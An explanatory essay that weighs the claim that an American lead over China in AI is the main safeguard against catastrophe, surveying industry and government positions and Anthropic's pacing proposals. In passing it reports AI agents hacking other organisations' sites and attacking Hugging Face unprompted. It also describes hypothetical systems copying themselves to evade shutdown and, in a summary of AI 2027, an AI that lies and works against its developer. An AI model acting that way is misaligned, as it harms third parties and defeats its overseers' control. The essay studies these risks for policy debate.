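# The argument that American victory in the AI race with China is the main safeguard against AI catastrophe

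## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

The claim is that the world's best protection against an AI catastrophe is for the United States and its democratic allies to stay ahead of China in building the most powerful AI systems. Company leaders and American officials have argued this since 2023, and most often since 2025. The fullest statement of the claim is Anthropic's *2028* (2026). Its main example is Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners in April 2026. Mythos can find flaws in software and chain them into attacks without human help. *2028* argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. Instead, defenders got it first, and the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all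 of 2025.

That example concerns a foreign government using AI as a weapon. "Catastrophe" also includes an AI system that nobody in either country can stop. It is harder to judge whether an American lead protects against that too.

### A strong form and a weak form

In its strong form, the claim is that American victory is the main safeguard, so other safeguards should give way where they slow the country down. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society, a critic who thinks the competition is real, sums up this outlook in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* as the belief that the first country to finish the race wins a permanent advantage, so the rational course is to accelerate as hard as possible and deny China chips and technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth came close to the strong form when he said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". The White House's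 *America's AI Action Plan* also describes a race for "global dominance", but the gains it promises are prosperity and national security, not protection against disaster.

The weak form is only that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one, other things equal. Many critics accept this. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, call the idea of a race that America must win at all costs fundamentally flawed, but grant that American superiority "can be beneficial on the margin". Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* goes further towards the strong form, granting that the more important AI becomes, the more it matters that the free world gets it first. But it holds that safety rules would hinder America too little to change who wins. Someone can therefore accept the weak form and also want strict regulation.

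The claim has a weak form, that an American lead is safer than a Chinese one if other things are equal, and a strong form, that American victory is the main safeguard against AI catastrophe. Trying to win changes those other things, such as how long a company tests a model before releasing it. Evidence that a Chinese lead would be bad therefore supports the weak form but leaves the strong form unproven.

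Anthropic's position is somewhere between the two. It ranks Chinese leadership in AI among the greatest threats to a good outcome, but it also supports safety talks with Chinese experts. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes the company as saying the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Pacing means developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up.

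### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts the dangers of advanced AI partly by who intends the harm. Misuse is when a person uses an AI system to do harm, such as a hacker who gets its help to attack critical infrastructure, while misalignment is when the system itself knowingly does harm its developer did not intend. A developer can counter misuse by guarding the model from theft, vetting customers and training the model to refuse harmful requests, but countering misalignment requires better oversight and training, and treating the model as an untrusted insider.

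Shah and colleagues count something as misuse only when it goes against the developer's wishes. That definition suits a company protecting its product, but it leaves out a government that builds a powerful system and uses it against its own citizens. An argument about which country should lead needs a wider definition, so misuse here means harm done when people deliberately use AI for attack, repression or crime. Those people may be a rival state, a third party such as a criminal gang, or whoever won the race.

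Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The researchers thought they were teaching it to collect the coin, but it had learned to go to that location.

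Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, contain or stop an AI system. For example, a system might copy itself to servers its developer cannot reach and keep running after the order to shut it down. Definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. Bengio and colleagues count only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, requires only that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A temporary failure could meet the European definition but fall well short of Bengio and colleagues' definition.

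Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but it is not the same thing. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. The companies paused training, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed training. The models had done things their developers did not want, but people could still stop them.

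According to Bengio and colleagues, the severe cases require three conditions: the system can undermine human control, it has some tendency to do so, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is; some find it implausible and others think human extinction possible. International competition most directly affects the third condition, because people choose how much access and authority to give an AI system, and they may skimp on safeguards if they expect early adopters to gain a lasting advantage. This is an example of race dynamics, the pressure on competitors to go faster and take less care because others might get ahead.

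Researchers in both countries use the concept. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written mostly by Chinese authors, lists loss of control over highly autonomous systems among catastrophic and existential risks, but cautions that the triggers for these risks are not yet well understood. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes AI behaviour that undermines control as already a major obstacle to safety testing. Its contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance.

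The winner of the race could still cause a catastrophe with an aligned system, because such a system does what its owner wants, and the owner may want something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think methods without this side effect are possible in principle. A country could therefore make its own government more dangerous by solving misalignment.

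### Who is ahead, and in what

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The main American builders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Meta and xAI also compete. Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance and MiniMax. Chinese companies have often released open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, though Anthropic sees them starting to withhold their best models.

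A lead in capability is usually measured by how many months the follower takes to match what the leader already has. TIME puts the average Chinese lag in language models at seven months. A lead in compute is an advantage in the computing power, mostly specialised chips, used to train and run AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts compute by owner instead of location and gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure omits smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

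So the United States can have about seven times the compute and still be only months ahead in what its models can do. Anthropic blames smuggling, Chinese use of data centres in other countries, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It wants tighter export controls, the US and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Arbel and Tokson think it is harder than that to stop capabilities from spreading. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and said little about the method. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Export controls affect the capability lead only through the compute lead, so even if they increase the compute lead, the capability lead may not grow.

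Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races, including the races to use AI in the economy and in national security. None of them has an obvious end. Anthropic itself warns that the word "race" falsely suggests a finish line. If there is no finish line, "victory" can only mean a lead that the leader has to keep renewing, unless it permanently disables its competitor. Arbel and Tokson consider one possible exception, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. That could make a small lead grow quickly, but they doubt it would last because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity.

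### Four ways a lead could protect

American leadership might keep the strongest systems out of rivals' hands. Anthropic hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would mean that China would not match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030. In the meantime, defenders could repair the weaknesses those models expose. This protection lasts only until the rival catches up, which would happen sooner if it stole the American models or distilled them (trained its own models on their outputs).

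The leading country might also set the rules that others follow. The countries where developers build the most advanced AI have the best chance to shape norms for it, and customers who depend on American chips and models may have to accept American terms. But those rules can be weak. Arbel and Tokson point out that soon after taking office in 2025, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order requiring basic safety reporting from AI companies.

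The argument most relevant to loss of control is that a developer with a comfortable lead has time to slow down. When two competitors are level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. But a company 12 months ahead has to choose to pause, and it can pause for at most 12 months before its rival catches up, assuming the rival keeps its pace. The effort to get that far ahead may also make developers less cautious. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied to Anthropic in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that he is not convinced a large American lead necessarily produces safer outcomes.

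Finally, the United States might bargain from strength. Anthropic thinks productive talks with China on AI safety are most likely when America has a large advantage in capabilities, which would give Beijing a reason to cooperate. Ding argues that tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation they are supposed to encourage. Some cooperation may not need leverage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that much safety research benefits every country with little or no loss of competitive advantage.

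The table pairs these four routes with the dangers. "Both" marks the cell that the weak and strong forms of the claim both depend on, "strong" marks the cells where the strong form's protection has to come from, and a dash marks the cells that neither form needs.

| Danger | Keeping systems from rivals | Setting the rules | Buying time for safety | Bargaining from strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
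| Misuse by a rival state | Both | – | – | – |
| Misuse by third parties | Strong | Strong | – | Strong |
| Misuse by the winner | – | Strong | – | – |
| Loss of control | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The strong form of the claim needs at least one marked cell in each row of the table to hold up. Third parties are in the table largely because of open-weight models, which the Singapore paper places 3 to 12 months behind the frontier and links to many incidents of misuse. American rules can restrain American releases, but to restrain Chinese ones the United States would have to hold back Chinese developers or reach an agreement with them. Misuse by the winner has only one marked cell, American rules, because the other routes restrain somebody else. Those rules would have to bind the United States itself.

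Preventing loss of control probably requires more than one route. The leader might use extra time to make its own system safe, but the follower reaches the same level some months later and could make the mistake the leader avoided. Someone then has to stop the follower from building the system, or persuade or require it to build safely.

The three competing positions are that democracies must lead in AI, that they should win a lead and then use it to work on safety, and that racing is itself the danger. Their supporters disagree about whether the risk of losing control of an AI system depends on who builds it, how racing affects caution, and how large a lead the United States has and can keep. They also disagree about whether companies use a lead for safety, whether a lead makes agreement with China easier, and whether a democratic winner could be trusted with the result.

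## The case that democracies must lead

Technology executives argued for years that regulation would make American companies lose ground to Chinese ones before anyone presented competition with China as an argument about safety. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the US Senate after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies and said that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

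### From lost business to the greatest risk of AI

The National Security Commission on AI, a federal panel led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, turned this into a military argument in 2021. "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans," it warned in its report. The commission wanted a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, and in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on advanced chips. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Transformer reports that a set of ideas about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across a broad range of tasks, then spread through Washington. According to these ideas, AGI would come soon and suddenly, and the first country to build it would dominate the others for good.

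In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology companies, reviewed the dangers people attribute to AI and ended with China: "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". He argued that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to spread that system abroad through the 5G networks it powers, the infrastructure loans it makes and consumer apps such as TikTok. His remedy was to drive Western AI to "absolute global dominance", and he summarized the aim as "We win, they lose" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He did not fear misalignment. He wrote that AI "doesn't have goals" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023) and will not want to kill anybody because it is not alive.

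Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, framed the argument as a contest between democracies and authoritarian governments in a Washington Post op-ed in July 2024. He wrote that the United States and its allies could spread AI's benefits widely, or authoritarian governments could use AI to entrench their power. "There is no third option," he added (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*). According to Axios (2024), he expected that if authoritarian governments took the lead, they would force companies to hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens and build cyberweapons to use against other countries. To prevent this, he called for better protection against model theft, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new global institutions, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

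Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to require safe AI, answered the same day. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), he agreed with Altman about security and export controls but said the op-ed did not address the full scope of the problem. He had a point, because every harm on Altman's list involves a government misusing AI that works as intended. A third possibility is that no government, democratic or authoritarian, can control the most powerful systems.

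Such messages became more common in 2025. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." In February, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote in Google's *Responsible AI* that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. Their post was by far the mildest version, as it never mentions China or suggests that leading would prevent a disaster. However, the new company principles it introduced dropped Google's old pledges on weapons and surveillance. In March, OpenAI told the White House that the right policies would ensure that "American-led AI built on democratic principles" prevailed over the Chinese Communist Party's authoritarian AI. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions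 of China in that document, with at least one supporting each policy proposal.

By then most of the industry agreed that America had to win but disagreed about how. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A trade group representing Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also resisted tighter controls. Anthropic wanted tighter controls to help America win.

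### The government's version

The Trump administration spoke of AI dominance from its first days. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* quotes an early executive order on the need to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and Vice President JD Vance's promise in Paris that American AI would remain "the gold standard worldwide". The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened with the race, then called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centres and less state regulation of AI.

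Some officials defined winning as gaining market share. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said it meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved. These officials did not expect a single decisive AI system to end the race. Because their goal was market share, Sacks could cite the race as a reason to export advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

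In 2026 officials began to describe the race as a safety measure. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Andreessen criticised Senator Bernie Sanders when he brought American and Chinese scientists together in Washington that April to discuss the "existential threat" from AI. Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was any country but the United States setting the global standard, according to Responsible Statecraft. In June he told the Economic Club of New York that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", which Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, interpreted as placing that risk above both safety and job losses. By September he was saying that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says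 it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

A few days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. When a reporter asked Trump about it the next day at his golf resort in Ireland, he replied that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be guardrails, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he also made the strong form of the claim, saying that winning would help to address the technology's risks, but did not explain how.

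House Speaker Mike Johnson took a more moderate line. Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, quotes him urging Congress to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium". Two days later he told reporters that a moratorium would cost America its edge over China, but that companies "can self-regulate" and should slow down if they wanted to. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reported that he also favoured independent auditors and more transparency from developers. These views are hard to reconcile, because if every leading American company slowed down by six months, China would gain as much ground as if Congress had ordered it. Johnson's objection to a moratorium must therefore rest partly on something other than China, such as distrust of government mandates.

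Even Bessent's position allowed for cooperation on dangers that the two countries share. By October the United States was planning to propose an emergency AI notification system with China, according to Brown (2026).

### The argument at its strongest

There is a serious argument behind the slogan "Whoever wins AI wins." Marc Thiessen, a Washington Post columnist, sets out much of it in *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026), relying on Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, a defence company that builds autonomous systems. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in long-range missiles during the Cold War, the United States could have caught up by building missiles faster. Brose thinks AI is different because better AI builds better AI, so the country in front also improves faster. "There's such a thing as losing a lead that is never recoverable," he says. He wants developers to be as careful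 as humanly possible, but he does not think they can slow down.

With the points that Andreessen and Altman add, the argument runs:

1. Advanced AI will give the country that leads in it decisive power over other countries.
2. An authoritarian state with that power would use it to repress its own people and coerce everyone else.
3. Once AI systems help to build their successors, a country that loses the lead may never recover it.
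4. The leading country's technology and rules spread to the rest of the world.

It follows that democracies must take the lead and keep it, and must not slow down in any way that could lose it.

Most people who repeat the conclusion accept only some of the premises. Officials who think AGI is a distraction have no obvious reason to believe that a lost lead can't be regained, and they argue instead from the spread of American technology. Brose's case is mostly about AI self-improvement.

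The premise about decisive power is the least developed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models turns into military domination. Factories, energy, engineers, minerals, alliances and logistics also matter in a war, so a country with slightly better models but far fewer shipyards might not dominate other countries. The premise is more plausible if the gap in capability becomes enormous, so it depends heavily on Brose's claims about self-improvement.

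Suppose AI in both countries improves according to the same law, so that the speed of progress depends only on how good the current systems are. The follower then repeats the leader's progress after a fixed delay, and a country that is six months behind stays six months behind. But the same delay produces a larger gap in capability when progress speeds up. If capability on some scale doubles every six months, the follower has half the leader's capability. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to one month and holds it there for half a year, the follower ends up with one sixty-fourth.

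Brose is right that a country that merely repeats the leader's steps will never catch up, but followers also copy the leader's models, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's o1. The leader may also run short of chips and electricity, as Arbel and Tokson expect.

Brose's reasoning also applies to China. If a lagging country cannot catch up, then China, which is behind, can overtake the United States only if the United States slows down by more than its lead. His argument is therefore strong against an open-ended halt but much weaker against a delay of a few weeks to test a model, at least while the lead is several months long. Enough small delays would eventually use up that lead.

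The country with the best models need not be the one whose technology and rules spread. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, supports Trump's position and argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight models on which everyone else builds. He thinks China is already ahead in the second contest. He reports that users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months and that developing countries are quickly coming to depend on Chinese AI. Leavy concludes that Amodei's plan would hurt America because its inspections and recalls are incompatible with open-weight releases. But if he is right about Qwen, a lead in capability does not ensure that American rules spread. And if America gave away its own best models to compete, nobody could later withdraw them from criminals.

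### Which catastrophe the argument is about

Most of the argument concerns misuse. In the scenarios of decisive power, repression and coercion, the AI system does what its owner wants. If a lost lead can't be recovered, this misuse could last indefinitely, which is a good reason to take it seriously.

Only the spread of the leader's rules could do much about misalignment, and only if those rules made developers look for it and fix it. The government's version of the argument rarely includes such rules. Bessent, for example, treats safety as depending on who sets the standard, regardless of what it requires. A country can run entirely on Sacks's American technology stack without anyone having tested the models for dangerous behaviour.

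The premise about self-improvement is a reason to keep the option of slowing down. If AI systems are building their successors and each generation arrives faster than the last, people have less time to find out what goals the new systems have. Brose's two instructions, to be as careful as possible and not to slow down, conflict whenever being careful takes time. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, armies and alliances.

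Andreessen can avoid this difficulty because he denies that AI systems could have aims of their own. If he is right, misuse is the only catastrophe left, and it makes sense to rank China first. Trump avoids it more bluntly, with his remark about things that won't happen. But the denial has become harder to defend since 2023. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models hacked other organisations' sites without being alive and without their developers wanting them to. Altman and Hassabis both take loss of control seriously, so they cannot use Andreessen's reasoning to put China first.

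Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, tries to cover both kinds of danger in *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race*, his Washington Examiner review of a paper by Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security. Laye lists "AI malfunctions" alongside autonomous warfare and surveillance states, and calls American leadership the indispensable condition for averting these dangers. By his account, Drexel insists that only a clear American lead will keep humanity safe. But when Laye describes what would happen if America failed to lead, he writes about China's authoritarian model prevailing and a ruthless regime deciding humanity's technological future, and he does not explain how American leadership would prevent a malfunction.

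To cover malfunctions, the argument needs a fifth premise, that American developers are less likely than Chinese ones to build a system that escapes human control, and that this would remain true while they were trying to win. Evidence of repression does not establish this premise, because a government that is brutal to its citizens can still be cautious about AI systems it might not be able to control.

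### Who profits from the argument

Many of the people who say America must win the race would make money from the policies they recommend, most clearly when they oppose regulation. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill to make AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill that September. The following year the American Edge Project, a group with funding from Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman also launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that in its view would help China gain AI superiority.

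AI companies have used the argument for more than fighting regulation. OpenAI invoked China in asking the government to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Wang's Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, around the time he was telling Congress that China was outspending America on AI. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

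Nvidia and Anthropic both start from the need to beat China but reach opposite conclusions about selling it chips, so the argument can support either policy and does not decide between them. David Edelman made a similar criticism of the government in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), saying that American talk of a race struck him more as "a rationalization of policy" after the fact.

None of this shows that the premises are false. Andreessen may have wanted to defeat SB 1047 to protect his investments, but whether the bill would have put China ahead depends on how many months the tests would have taken and how long the American lead was. Transformer accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and discloses that its own main funder has close links with Anthropic. Most participants in this debate have a financial interest, which is not enough to refute their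 arguments.

A company's interest matters when the public has to take its word for something. Outsiders can judge for themselves whether China's government represses people, but they can't easily check how much a safety test would delay a product. A company that wants to avoid the test has a reason to exaggerate the delay. It would be sensible to discount such estimates heavily unless the company shows how it reached them.

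The commercial explanation also fits poorly with the events of September 2026, when some of the most prominent figures in the industry asked for a slowdown and politicians cited China to refuse one. Motives still varied within the industry. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Altman and Zuckerberg, unlike Amodei, see the race mainly as an economic one, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). Whatever their reasons, the companies had earlier helped persuade officials of the argument, and by September those officials no longer needed persuading.

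### Can Hassabis hold both views?

About a week after the Google post appeared, Hassabis told Axios at the AI Action Summit in Paris that safety becomes harder as AI becomes more of a race. He said rules to control AI work only if most nations agree to them. "It has to be international," he said, because otherwise nations would end up competing. He did not say how to get most nations to agree. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement on AI safety, which critics already thought too weak because it lacked enforceable commitments.

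The two statements are consistent, since Hassabis can prefer that democracies lead and also believe that the contest for the lead is dangerous. The Google post is compatible with the second view. It announces an updated safety framework that covers the risk of an autonomous system "deliberately undermining human control", and it welcomes common standards from the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization. Hassabis and Manyika evidently thought that misalignment needed its own remedies, whoever was ahead.

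Acting on both views is difficult. Google competes with OpenAI and Anthropic as well as with Chinese companies, and each model it releases pressures the others to hurry. If democracies can lead only by going as fast as possible, as Brose believes, then pursuing what Hassabis wanted in the Google post creates the danger he described in Paris. International rules could remove the conflict by slowing everyone down together, which is what he was asking for. Without them, his position supports the weak form of the claim but not the strong form, because he thinks the race for the lead is one of the things that make AI unsafe.

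## The case for winning a lead and spending it on safety

Some people who fear losing control of AI as much as Hassabis does still want the United States to get far ahead of China. They argue that anyone who is careful in a close race risks losing it, so caution requires a comfortable lead.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei is the best-known holder of this view. For about two years he explained how democracies could win a lead, and only then called for spending it on safety.

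### From an alliance of democracies to a safety margin

Amodei set out what he called an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the benefits of AI. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting advantage, which might be only temporary, to build military superiority as a stick, and would share the benefits of AI as a carrot with any country that supported it. More and more countries would join, until the coalition's isolated rivals were better off giving up the competition and taking the same bargain.

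This is a plan for protecting democracy. It includes moving fast, and it doesn't require the coalition to be careful with its own AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already connected the lead to safety in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He thought AI systems could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027 and then compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. During that year, developers would have to align systems much smarter than themselves, with little time to understand each generation before the next arrived. If the United States were only two months ahead of China, he argued, it would have no margin for safety and would rush through that period. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" some of that time for extra alignment work. He also wanted much tighter security at American laboratories, because a spy who stole a model's weights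 (its trained parameters) or the key algorithms could immediately wipe out the lead.

Aschenbrenner and Brose both start from the prospect of AI that improves itself. Brose concludes that the leader can't slow down, but Aschenbrenner thinks slowing down would be most valuable while AI is improving itself, so the leader should reach that stage with a large enough lead to do so.

DeepSeek released a rival to OpenAI's o1 in January 2025. Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too. He concluded that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", though they might have suggested that a long lead was unrealistic.

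*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes what spending a lead on safety would involve. In late 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds evidence that its best system, Agent-4, is working against it. OpenBrain's Chinese rival is about two months behind. In one ending, the committee in charge presses on for fear of China, and AI systems later wipe out humanity.

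In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the channel through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts and brings in outside alignment researchers. They catch Agent-4 lying, and the company shuts it down and starts again from weaker models whose reasoning people can read. To stay ahead of China in the meantime, the president makes the other leading American companies give up most of their compute to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. Humanity survives, but the two-month lead is not enough on its own. Success also takes an emergency government takeover of the industry's chips and some luck with alignment, and AI 2027 does not recommend this course as a plan.

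### A lead that nobody spends

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, set the desired lead at 12 to 24 months and presented two scenarios. In the bad one, Washington has left gaps in its chip controls and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China's government and companies adopt AI faster than America's, its military hackers get into more of the world's infrastructure, and its cheap data centres win customers in poorer countries. In the good one, Washington has closed the gaps and cracked down on distillation. Anthropic expects a compute advantage to compound because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and its models then help to build their successors.

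Anthropic also makes the safety argument against a close race, and it complains that few Chinese laboratories publish safety evaluations, but its paper doesn't explain how to use a lead to make AI safer. In the paper's good scenario, democracies use the extra time to set norms for AI and strengthen their defences against hackers, but no developer uses it to hold back a model. The American lead in that scenario is still growing in 2028, whereas it would probably be shrinking if American companies were slowing down to work on safety.

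Amodei still gave the alliance of democracies a central place in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June essay on how slowly political institutions respond to AI. The Decoder called the essay's picture of like-minded democracies walling themselves off with supply chains and export controls "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

### What changed in September 2026

Three months later, Amodei asked developers to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He thought that this progress, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

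The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets without being asked to, including the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it, since similar but milder ones had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

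He also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he wrote that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, alignment researchers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

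Pacing, as Amodei defines it, would not halt training, but outside evaluators would confirm that companies had taken enough time to align and safeguard each model. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, without waiting for its competitors.
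2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Competition with China limits how much America can slow down for safety. Bauschard quotes Amodei agreeing with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and reports Amodei's condition that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead. Unlike Bessent, who treats the lead as something to protect, Amodei treats it as time America can use to work on safety.

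For the third step, Amodei wanted strict verification, because the United States could lose its advantage if it restrained itself and China only pretended to. In the near term, he said, any global slowdown should preserve the lead of the United States and its allies. He also called for tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips and model weights and on its use of distillation, according to *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网).

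Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would provide more time without sacrificing America's lead. But if only the democracies slow down, they gain that time by giving up some of their lead. To gain time and keep the lead, they need China to slow down too, either by agreement or because it runs short of chips and of American models to copy. His plan for slowing down therefore still depends on the export controls in his plan for getting ahead.

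### A pause only if China joins

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also bar companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. This is meant to keep AI systems from building their own successors without anyone understanding the process. Amodei rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

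In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, estimates how much time the waiting period would gain. In his group's median forecasts, a rule that began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These forecasts are very uncertain, but even with assumptions generous to the rule, the delay is well short of the year or two that Amodei wants.

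On 6 December Amodei wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that a global pause including China was worth attempting. He put the chances of China joining at "very low", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He also doubted that such an agreement would last, as EconoTimes reported in *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). He thought a general slowdown was more realistic, with democracies regulating their own developers and constraining China through security measures and export controls. China, in his view, would restrain itself because powerful AI also threatens the Communist Party's rule.

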